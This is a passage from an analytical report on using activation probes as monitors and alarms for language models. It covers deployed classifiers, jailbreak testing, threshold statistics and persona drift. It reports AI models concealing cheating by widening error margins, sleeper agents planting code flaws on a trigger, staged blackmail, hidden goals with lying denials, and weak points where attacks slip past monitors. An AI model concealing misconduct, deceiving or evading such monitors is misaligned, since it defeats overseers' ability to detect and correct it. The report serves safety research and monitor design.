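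Anthropic documented two cases of concealment in early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task, despite instructions not to look it up. It submitted the number anyway and widened the stated margin of error so the result would not look suspicious. Directions associated with cheating were active, but the system card includes no emotion readings for either case. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on both. Flat readings would mean thresholds on emotion miss this kind of deception, while a clear emotional pattern would support Anthropic's interpretation.

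## Activation probes as alarms in deployed systems

Anthropic has used its emotion readings mainly to search records of finished training sessions. An alarm has to work on live conversations and use little enough compute to check all of them. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each added activation probes of this kind to their safeguards to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks or weapons.

### Sleeper agents

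In an earlier and more ambitious experiment, in 2024, Anthropic tested whether probes could detect a model's own intention to misbehave. The researchers used "sleeper agents", models trained to turn harmful on a cue. One wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. The researchers built the probe's direction from only two short texts, in which an AI answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is helpful. They took each reading at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and the AUROC was 0.993. The date made little difference to the readings when the prompt had nothing to do with code, so the probe was detecting what the model was about to do and not merely the year.

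The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked. Even a random direction, the best of 1,000, reached 0.953. They found that the difference between prompts that would trigger the flaws and prompts that wouldn't was one of the largest in the model's activations, so many methods would have picked it up. They warned that the training that created the sleeper agents may also have created this difference, so a model that became deceptive in another way might not have it. *Curved Inference II* (2026) similarly argues that training a model on a two-way cue tends to sort its activations into two separate groups, and that deception that develops gradually over a conversation is unlikely to do this.

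Later tests give these doubts some support. At its threshold, the best-known deception probe did barely better than chance on models Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie. Haralambiev adds that the early successes, including the one with sleeper agents, all depend on the model being in some sense dishonest. The sleeper-agent experiment showed that a probe can detect a bad intention planted by researchers, but it is weak evidence that a probe can detect one that arises without being planted.

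### Screening requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes a prompt and estimate whether the prompt is a request for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because attackers and defenders often ask about the same things. The harmless test cases therefore included requests to explain how a famous breach happened or to check code for weaknesses.

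The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The simplest probe, which averages its readings over all tokens, missed 13.7% of short harmful prompts and 99.1% of very long ones. The additional tokens in a long prompt dilute the average, as in the earlier example of the reply with 95 extra tokens.

Using the highest reading avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because each additional token is another chance to cross the threshold. If one harmless token in a million crosses it, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens will set off the alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens will set it off 59% of the time. In the tests, one probe based on maximum readings caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

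DeepMind's researchers tried several compromises. One design, MultiMax, scores the tokens in several ways and adds up the highest score from each. The design they selected for further tests calculates a weighted average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens, with learned weights that favour the most informative ones, and uses the highest average. A short harmful passage can then set off the alarm, but a single odd token is less likely to. The researchers also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their performance. The two they kept also relied on maximum scores.

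The table compares the averaging probe and the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to classify each prompt from its text.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, short harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
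| Missed, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed, long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed, attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed, attacks rewritten to avoid detection | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe did about as well as Flash on single prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Flash was clearly better at the last two kinds of attack, so the researchers combined them in a rule with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

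- if the reading is τ₁ or lower, treat the prompt as harmless;
- if it is between τ₁ and τ₂, ask the language model;
- if it is τ₂ or higher, treat the prompt as harmful.

Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Some versions of the rule beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so more data could change the ranking, but the saving is too large to be in doubt.

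The rule's weak point is the lower threshold, because a harmful prompt that scores below it never reaches the language model. DeepMind's researchers state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They cite other work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and may be impossible. Probes may still stop many less determined attackers, and DeepMind's findings informed the ones that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

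### Screening conversations with Claude

Anthropic's system also follows the reply, since a request may look harmless until the model begins to answer it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, designed it to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in three steps:

1. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at each token of every exchange. The system keeps a moving average of the results, so that one high reading has less effect.
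2. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange as text. This classifier is a smaller Claude model that Anthropic trained for the purpose.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a "shadow deployment", recording its verdicts without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused in a live deployment. The probe's threshold can be low because the second classifier clears most of the exchanges that cross it, without the user noticing.

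The 0.05% includes every flagged exchange, harmful or not. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, and it is lower if some of the flags were correct. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges went undetected.

The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier one that ran a language model on every exchange. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the separate 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion.

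Combining the probe with the text classifier also detected attacks better than using either alone. On a collection of past attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the classifier tended to miss different attacks. The activations therefore helped in practice, despite the information ceiling that applies when a text classifier receives the whole exchange.

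To test the defence, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found no universal jailbreak that drew out even half the detail an unprotected model would give. They did find one serious weakness, a method that worked for more than five of the questions.

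That is the lowest rate of any system in the study, but the numbers are small. Testers of the previous version, a cascade of two text classifiers, found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, so finding one is no real sign of improvement. Testers of the oldest version found 13 in 695,000, a rate that would give 3.7 on average. Even at that rate, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time if weaknesses turned up at random. The cost saving is much better established than any gain in robustness. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

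### Responses to a crossed threshold

What a company does when a reading crosses the threshold determines how many false alarms it can tolerate.

| Response | What happens | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The system records the event and the model carries on | A reviewer's time |
| Escalate | A slower, more accurate check examines the case | Computing power and perhaps a short delay |
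| Refuse | The user gets no answer | A legitimate request goes unanswered |
| Stop | An agent's task ends partway through | Unfinished work, which may be worse than none |

Logging an alarm doesn't prevent the harm, but it can lead to a suspended account or a correction in the next round of training. It suits readings whose meaning is still uncertain. Escalation passes the decision to a second check, so it works only as well as that check does. Refusing works well when the answer itself is dangerous, as with weapon designs. Stopping is the natural response to an agent that is misusing its access, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent was halfway through moving a company's records, a mistaken stop could leave them in two places.

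OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that monitor two of the three GPT-5.6 models during some higher-risk uses. When the classifiers detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs. It then either blocks the reply or resumes it, so a false alarm at the first stage only delays the reply. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring as a whole caught 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity conversations.

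The UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks of the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers had information about the safeguards that ordinary attackers would not have. OpenAI worked to block each method they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

A person can also make the second check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, that checks for unauthorised actions by the model. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action. When a customer's own software is running the model, the task stops instead. OpenAI warns that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

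An alarm also needs a rule for when the probe fails. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for running probes on live models. A probe can run alongside the model, where it adds no delay but can only record what it detects. The model can also wait for the probe at chosen tokens, which allows the probe to end the reply. If the probe takes too long, the reply either continues unchecked ("fail open") or ends ("fail closed"), depending on the operator's settings. Khatri considers failing closed appropriate where unchecked output is worse than a truncated reply. That is true of weapon designs, but a truncated reply could be disastrous for the panicking parent in the earlier example.

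These responses all act on the model's output or its task and do not change its internal state. The systems monitor that state without regulating it, so they provide no evidence for the regulatory claim.

### Whose condition the alarm measures

The evidential claim is better supported. DeepMind's selected probe flagged 91.4% of short attacks and 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so a high reading was about 130 times as common among the attacks. This association is strong, and companies found it useful enough to build products around it. But it links high readings to harmful requests, which are part of the model's situation.

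The earlier comparison of two models suggests a way to tell whether an alarm measures the situation or the model's own condition. We can ask whether the correct verdict would change if another model processed the same text. For the Gemini probes it would not, because the training labels describe the prompt. The labels for Anthropic's probe describe the whole exchange, including what Claude wrote, but another model that wrote the same words would get the same label. But a request for code from "2024" is dangerous when sent to the sleeper agent and harmless when sent to the original model.

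The Gemini and Claude probes therefore classify situations using the model's internal data and, like GAVEL's rules, need someone to name the danger in advance. Neither probe has been trained to detect a model rigging a test or resorting to blackmail on its own initiative. The deployments show that probe readings are useful and take little compute, but not that they can cover dangers nobody has listed.

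OpenAI's monitor for Astra checks the model's own conduct, but it works from text. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor is given the model's inputs, written reasoning and actions, along with the results of those actions. The card also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, which makes such a monitor less reliable. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative.

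Anthropic has used a model's internal activations to review its conduct during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated search for transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. A feature here is a direction in the activations that software has found without being given a concept to look for. The search found cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one session, a feature associated with guilt and shame was active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. If Anthropic calculates the percentile from the same transcripts, each feature will flag about 1% of them however well the model behaves. That suits reviewers with a fixed amount of time, but an alarm on live traffic should not go off when nothing is wrong.

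Research probes have come closer to such an alarm. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes to be false. In most of the training examples, the text itself reveals the lie. For instance, an assistant might answer a question deceptively and then reply "Yes" when the user asks whether the answer was accurate.

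The researchers then tested the probe on two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. One model is lying, and the text gives no clue which. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals, so the larger dataset and more complex probe seem to have helped.

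Hollinsworth and colleagues also used their probes to monitor AI agents, some of which had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's readings for the answers "No" and "Yes". On one set of tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor given only the agent's actions. The text monitor did not have the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), which may explain part of the probe's small advantage.

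The doubt about sleeper agents applies here too, because researchers supplied both the hidden goals and the side tasks. The method also requires the model to represent its denial as false. A model like Haralambiev's, which had learned to justify its hostility, might deny having done anything wrong without representing that denial as false. It would be less likely to represent as true the claim that it had done only what the user asked, so a factual question may work better than a moral one. The question about unrequested actions would still miss harm that the user requested, so a company would also need probes like those for Gemini and Claude.

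## Choosing the threshold

A probe produces readings, but nothing in the readings determines where the alarm should sound. That depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Let p be the probability of harm at a given reading. If the alarm would prevent the harm, sounding it is worthwhile when:

p × cost of a missed case > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever p, the probability that a case is real, is above 1%. If a missed case is only nine times as bad, the alarm should sound whenever p is above 10%. Two companies with the same model and probe can therefore be right to choose different thresholds.

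### Missed cases against false alarms

Suppose readings from harmless and harmful sessions each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 for harmless sessions and 3 for harmful ones. Suppose also that 100 of every million sessions are harmful.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 158,600 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 22,700 | 50 |
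| 4 | 0.13% | 1,350 | 84 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 catches 34 more harmful sessions and adds about 630 false alarms for each. Lowering it from 3 to 2 catches another 34 and adds about 4,000 false alarms for each. Of these three thresholds, 4 is best if catching one more harmful session is worth fewer than 630 false alarms, 3 is best if it is worth between 630 and 4,000, and 2 is best if it is worth more than 4,000. The AUROC can't guide this choice because it is 0.92 at every threshold.

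It is often hard to put a price on either mistake. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, describe a common alternative, which is to fix a limit on one kind of error and then make the other as rare as possible. Their example is cancer diagnosis, where telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy is the worse mistake, so that is the error to limit. Designers of AI alarms usually do the reverse and limit false alarms. Gao writes the aim as choosing the threshold t that solves:

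maximise (share of unsafe cases caught at t), subject to (false-alarm rate at t) ≤ α

The budget α is still a judgement about costs, because someone has to decide how many needless interruptions are tolerable.

### When harm is rare

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny can still produce mostly false alarms. Take one million interactions, of which 100 are unsafe, and an alarm that detects 90% of the unsafe ones and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It sounds for 90 unsafe interactions and for about 1,000 of the 999,900 safe ones:

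P(unsafe | alarm) = 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

The evidential claim easily holds here, since an unsafe interaction is 900 times as likely as a safe one to set off the alarm. But unsafe interactions are so rare that 11 out of 12 alarms are false.

Detecting more unsafe interactions would hardly increase the share of alarms that are correct. Detecting all 100 would raise it to only 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 47%.

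Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. Axelsson's example is a small site that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per record, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the software missed nothing. For two thirds to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.001%. Axelsson expected that security staff would soon learn to ignore an alarm that was nearly always wrong, and notes that people in the security field have long known that an electronic alarm is easiest to get past during the day, when staff are used to false alarms and more likely to be lax.

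Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. A reviewer who reads 12 flagged transcripts to find one unsafe interaction is using their time well, but a system that stops 12 tasks to prevent one harm may not be worth having. Small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate matter too. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), a filter for fraudulent emails sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 750 if the true rate is 1.5%. The difference would barely show on a test set with equal numbers of legitimate and fraudulent emails.

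### Many checks in one task

An agent working on a long task may pass through the same alarm many times. If each check of a safe task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, a task with 20 checks has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. But readings from the same task are usually related, which changes the chance. With ten checks, it would be 5% if they always agreed and 50% if no two ever went off in the same task. Gao points out that the company therefore can't work out the false-alarm rate per task from the rate per check, however much data it collects on single checks.

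To control false alarms over a whole task, engineers can set the threshold using the highest score from each task. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for models that control robots, using only successful attempts. Suppose engineers have the highest scores from 99 safe tasks and set the threshold at the fifth largest. If the next safe task is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five and causing a false alarm. This rate applies to the whole task, no matter how many checks there are or how closely they are related.

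### Why 59 safe cases

That 5% is an average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. With an unlucky sample, the threshold will be too low and the true rate will be above 5%. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each so that no more than 5% of the cases they wanted to protect exceeded it. The true error rate was above 5% for about half of these thresholds.

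A company that wants to be 95% sure needs a higher threshold, and the highest one its data can justify is the largest reading among its n safe cases. Call L the reading that exactly 5% of all safe cases exceed. The largest reading in the sample is too low only if all n cases happen to fall below L. Each does so with probability 0.95, so the requirement is:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

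The company therefore needs at least 59 independent safe cases. A 10% limit requires 29, a 1% limit requires 299, and the 0.1% limit in the base-rate example requires 2,995. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to be the largest reading in the sample, which may miss most of the harmful cases. More data allows a lower threshold. For a 5% limit, Gao could use the second-largest reading with 100 safe cases and the twelfth-largest with 372.

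The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. A company that sets a separate threshold for each context, as in the earlier example of tragedies and server work, needs 59 cases per context.

The same formula applies to missed cases, with harmful examples in place of safe ones. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) considers a dataset on mesothelioma, a rare cancer. Limiting missed diagnoses to 5% with 95% confidence would require at least 59 patients with the disease, not counting those used for training, but the whole dataset had only 31. The paper avoids this minimum by assuming that the measurements follow bell curves, so the limit on missed diagnoses is only as reliable as that assumption.

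### Four tests of activation alarms

Gao applied these requirements to probes in four settings. The table gives the results for the main activation probe in each setting. Gao set the thresholds on separate safe cases at 95% confidence.

| Test | What the probe predicts | AUROC | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.945 | 50% | 65% |
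| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.934 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output | 0.803 | 5% | 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent using a website will fail at its task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had set a target of 80% detection at both limits, and no probe reached it. At the 5% limit, combining the probe with a monitor that reads the text raised detection from 50% to 64% in the first test but made no difference in the second. In both tests, the combination beat the text monitor alone, which caught 38% in the first and 61% in the second. The last test had only 23 independent safe cases, too few to set a threshold for either limit, so Gao set none. Without a threshold the alarm never goes off, which could be misreported as a false-alarm rate of zero.

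The AgentDojo result shows how misleading AUROC can be. The agent was Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and the probe read its activations just after it processed the planted instruction and before it acted. Gao ran each case ten times. The main probe, which used only the last token, caught 2 of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. A second probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, ranked individual runs much better, with an AUROC of 0.922, but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% limit.

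The invented bell curves above have almost the same AUROC, and an alarm based on them would catch 64% of harmful sessions at a 5% false-alarm limit. The difference comes from the highest safe readings. Suppose that 18 safe cases have a reading of 1, two more have readings of 8 and 9, and every harmful case has a reading of 5. Each harmful case ranks above 18 of the 20 safe ones, so the AUROC is 0.9. But a 5% limit allows only one false alarm among the 20 safe cases, so the threshold has to be 8 and the alarm misses every harmful case.

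Gao gives two caveats. First, the test had 38 unsafe cases, short of the planned minimum of 40, so Gao labels the result insufficiently supported. This matters little to the main finding, because even if the alarm had caught two more cases, it would have caught only 2 of 40. The second caveat, the retry design, matters more. The AUROC of 0.922 is for single runs, but the test counted a false alarm if any of a case's harmless runs set off the alarm, so the threshold had to allow for ten chances of a high reading. This is a stress test for systems that retry their tasks, and it does not estimate how the alarm would perform when an agent runs once or stops at the first alarm. When Gao recalculated the results with one run per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% limit, and the combination of text and main probe caught 2. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion.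 The test also used only one layer of one model, and Gao does not conclude that activation alarms fail in general.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with monitors that read the record of an agent's actions, rather than a model's activations, and warn when its task is likely to fail. When false alarms were capped at 10%, the monitors produced no alerts in 25 of 48 test runs. They sorted tasks into a few risk levels, and successful tasks reached the top level so often that any threshold meeting the cap had to lie above it. On the benchmark where the method worked best, one version caught 84% of failures with 9% false alarms.

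Designers could instead train a probe for the strict thresholds at which they will use it. Gao tried this on the refusal test by training the probe to rank cases well only in the range where the false alarm rate was below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% limit caught only 57%, compared with 72% for the original probe. Gao had examined the test results before trying either version, so the improvement is tentative and needs further testing.

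### When deployment differs from calibration

All of these guarantees assume that the cases an alarm is used on come from the same distribution as the safe cases used to set its threshold. On AgentDojo, they apparently did not. The main probe's threshold for the 10% limit should have kept false alarms below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but 14 of the 75 test cases with harmless runs (18.7%) set off the alarm. Gao calculates that this would happen less than 0.2% of the time if both sets of cases came from the same distribution. The two sets used the same model and code but different tasks.

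The share of ordinary messages that a threshold flags also varies between datasets. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several safety monitors to flag 1% of the opening messages in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, after removing those marked as toxic. The same thresholds flagged 2.0–3.6% of messages in another collection, LMSYS-Chat. A company that calibrated on conversations unlike those of its own users could get two or three times as many alarms as it planned for.

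An overall false-alarm rate can also hide differences between tasks. At the 5% limit on AgentDojo, the text monitor's overall rate was 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14%.

A company can check the false-alarm rate after release and adjust the threshold, because safe interactions are plentiful. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared statistical methods for monitoring a model as it writes and found a single calibrated threshold simple and effective, but warned that the quality of the signal limits how well the monitor works. Calibration can hold false alarms to a chosen rate, but it can't improve how well the signal separates harmful interactions from safe ones.

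### How doctors set cut-offs

Medicine has the same problem but much better data on what happens to people on either side of a cut-off. Doctors used to diagnose diabetes at a fasting blood sugar of 140 mg/dL, and now do so at 126. According to *Simplifying the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus*, the old cut-off was too high, judging by the risk of retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes), and missed people whose disease was already severe enough to cause complications.

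The best-documented choice of threshold is for gestational diabetes, which doctors first detect in pregnancy. The original criteria, more than 40 years old, identified women likely to develop diabetes later, but not necessarily pregnancies at risk. To find out which pregnancies were at risk, the HAPO study measured the blood sugar of about 25,000 pregnant women in several countries and recorded how the births went. The women's doctors saw the results only if blood sugar was very high, so that treatment would not obscure the connection between blood sugar and birth outcomes.

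An international panel used the data to set new cut-offs in *International Association of Diabetes and Pregnancy Study Groups Recommendations on the Diagnosis* (2010). Risk rose steadily with blood sugar and there were "no obvious thresholds at which risks increased", so the panel had to choose one. It compared the blood sugar levels at which the odds of certain outcomes, such as an unusually heavy baby, were 1.5, 1.75 and 2 times the odds at the average level.

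| Odds relative to average blood sugar | Fasting cut-off | Women over at least one cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 90 mg/dL | 25% |
| 1.75 | 92 mg/dL | 16.1% |
| 2 | 95 mg/dL | 8.8% |

(The last column also includes women over the matching cut-offs one and two hours after a sugary drink.) The panel chose 1.75, reasoning that a ratio of 2 would exclude many women whose risk was nearly as high. *Reassessment of the new diagnostic thresholds for gestational diabetes mellitus* calls the choice "arbitrary". The data didn't determine the choice, but the panel could see how much risk and how many diagnoses came with each option, which is more than designers of AI alarms usually know.

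HAPO established that high blood sugar was evidence of a riskier birth, but a trial was needed to test whether diagnosing and treating more women would help. Crowther, Samuel and colleagues (2022), in *Lower versus Higher Glycemic Criteria for Diagnosis of Gestational Diabetes*, randomly assigned 4,061 women in New Zealand to the panel's cut-offs or to higher ones, with a fasting limit of 99. Doctors diagnosed 15.3% of the women under the lower cut-offs, compared with 6.1% under the higher ones, and also induced more labours and prescribed more drugs in the lower cut-off group. The share of unusually large babies was almost identical, at 8.8% and 8.9% respectively.

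The case for the higher cut-offs is less clear for the 373 women in the trial whose results fell between the two sets. Among them, those who received treatment had fewer large babies than those who did not. These women made up only 9% of the participants, so a benefit to them could easily be missed in the overall figure. The lower cut-offs may therefore help the women they add, but whether that benefit justifies treating all of them is a matter of judgement.

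Later trials can also support a lower cut-off. In 2017, American guidelines lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which was controversial. NEJM Clinician reports that randomised trials have since supported lower treatment targets, and that the guideline that replaced the 2017 one keeps the 130/80 threshold.

### What would count as an outcome for a model

The equivalent of HAPO would be to record readings from many real sessions without acting on them, then find out which sessions led to harm. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it recorded verdicts for a month without enforcing them, but it measured how often the system flagged an exchange, not what happened afterwards. In HAPO, birth followed within months of the blood test and hospitals recorded every baby's weight, but nobody routinely records what a user did with a chatbot's answer.

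This is harder when harm is rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a company would have to examine about 590,000 random sessions to expect 59 harmful ones, the minimum for certifying that an alarm misses no more than 5%. Examining only the flagged sessions would never reveal the cases the alarm missed. Small audits of unflagged sessions are not very informative either. If reviewers checked 10,000 of them and found no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million, three times the total in the base-rate example.

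A trial like Crowther's would need even more. A company would need about 630,000 sessions in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that a lower threshold had halved the harm, from 100 to 50 sessions per million. If the harm occurred only once in a million sessions, detecting a halving would take about 63 million sessions in each group. Large providers have enough traffic for that, but they would have to learn how every session ended.

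If a serious harm is too rare to count, a threshold can be based on a milder and more common outcome. HAPO included enough large babies to count, and although most of them were not injured, large babies are more likely to be injured at birth. For a coding agent, the milder outcome might be rigged tests or files deleted without permission, which engineers can verify from the agent's records. A threshold set this way would be well founded for those kinds of misconduct. It would protect against worse kinds only if the same readings also came before them, and the models that rig tests under pressure may not be the ones that help users build weapons.

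Staged tests can produce many cases of serious misconduct. An early version of Claude blackmailed someone in 22% of runs, so 59 cases would take only about 270 runs. But repeated runs of a few scenarios are not independent cases. The scenarios are also unlike most of a model's real work, so using them to set the threshold would assume that results carry over from one set of tasks to another. That assumption failed on AgentDojo even between two sets of similar tasks. Reports of real incidents avoid that problem, but they include only harm that someone noticed and traced to the model.

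For the worst harms, a company cannot responsibly wait for enough cases to measure how often its alarm misses them. It can measure false alarms accurately, which helps explain why AI alarms usually have a limit on false alarms but no certified limit on missed cases. A threshold set this way mainly reflects how many interruptions the company will accept. Gao did not measure the burden of reviewing an alarm or of blocking a safe action, so data is still lacking even for deciding how many false alarms to accept.

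## Holding activations inside a normal range

A threshold can trigger a change to the activations as well as an alarm. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind on two chatbots in *The Assistant Axis*. Their study is one of the most direct tests so far of the regulatory claim that holding a model within limits makes it safer.

### The Assistant Axis

A language model learns to continue the speech of almost any character before developers train it to reply as a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues studied where the assistant sits among these characters in three models whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

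They drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, under five differently worded instructions, which makes 1,200 replies per role. It also answered the same questions as itself. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the replies in which the model had fully taken on the character. They then calculated a direction at each layer:

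Assistant Axis = mean default activation − mean of the role averages

Like the deception and emotion directions, this one is a difference between averages. A high reading means the model is close to its usual assistant character, and a low reading means it is closer to the average of the other characters.

The researchers also calculated the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the default replies. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end, and the direction was similar to the Assistant Axis (a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer). The Assistant Axis is still only one way to define such an axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs a similar one but uses it as a measuring scale, without assuming that the assistant has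 a single direction.

Steering activations along the axis changed behaviour. When Qwen was told to be an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

### Persona drift

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its assistant character during a conversation. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The readings stayed mostly near the assistant end in coding and writing, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

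Readings tended to be low after users pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, demanded to know what its experience was like, disclosed painful feelings, or asked for writing in a particular voice. Technical questions and requests for editing or practical instructions kept the reading high.

Long coding sessions may be less stable than these short ones. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At various points they copied the session so far and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. They tested 23 models on one representative session, and 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler, on a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like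 manner. The drop often appeared at the earliest point measured. But the test measured only manner, and a model can become less assistant-like, for example by saying it likes Python, without causing harm.

To test whether drift is linked to harm, Lu and colleagues started 2,750 conversations with a role and an innocent question, then followed each with 440 different harmful requests. The lower the reading on the first reply, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The reading therefore accounts for only 15–27% of the variation in compliance (the square of the correlation). One reason is that the axis measures distance from the assistant, not what kind of character the model has adopted. For example, the model complied more often as a demon than as an angel, though the two roles lie at similar distances.

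This test therefore supports the evidential claim more strongly for high readings than for low ones. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. Replies far from it only sometimes did, so a low reading was a weak sign of danger.

### A lasting state or a response to input

The Assistant Axis reading seems to depend mainly on the latest user message, whereas body temperature depends heavily on what it was a minute earlier. Lu and colleagues used the meaning of each user message to predict the reading of the reply that followed. The message explained 53–77% of the variation in the reading, but only 10% of the variation in how much it changed from the previous reply.

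Two simple models help to interpret these numbers. In the first, the reading r is a lasting state, and each message m pushes it up or down:

r(now) = r(before) + push(m now)

The latest message would then determine the change completely, which is far from what the researchers found. In the second model, the reading is only a response to the latest message:

r(now) = f(m now)

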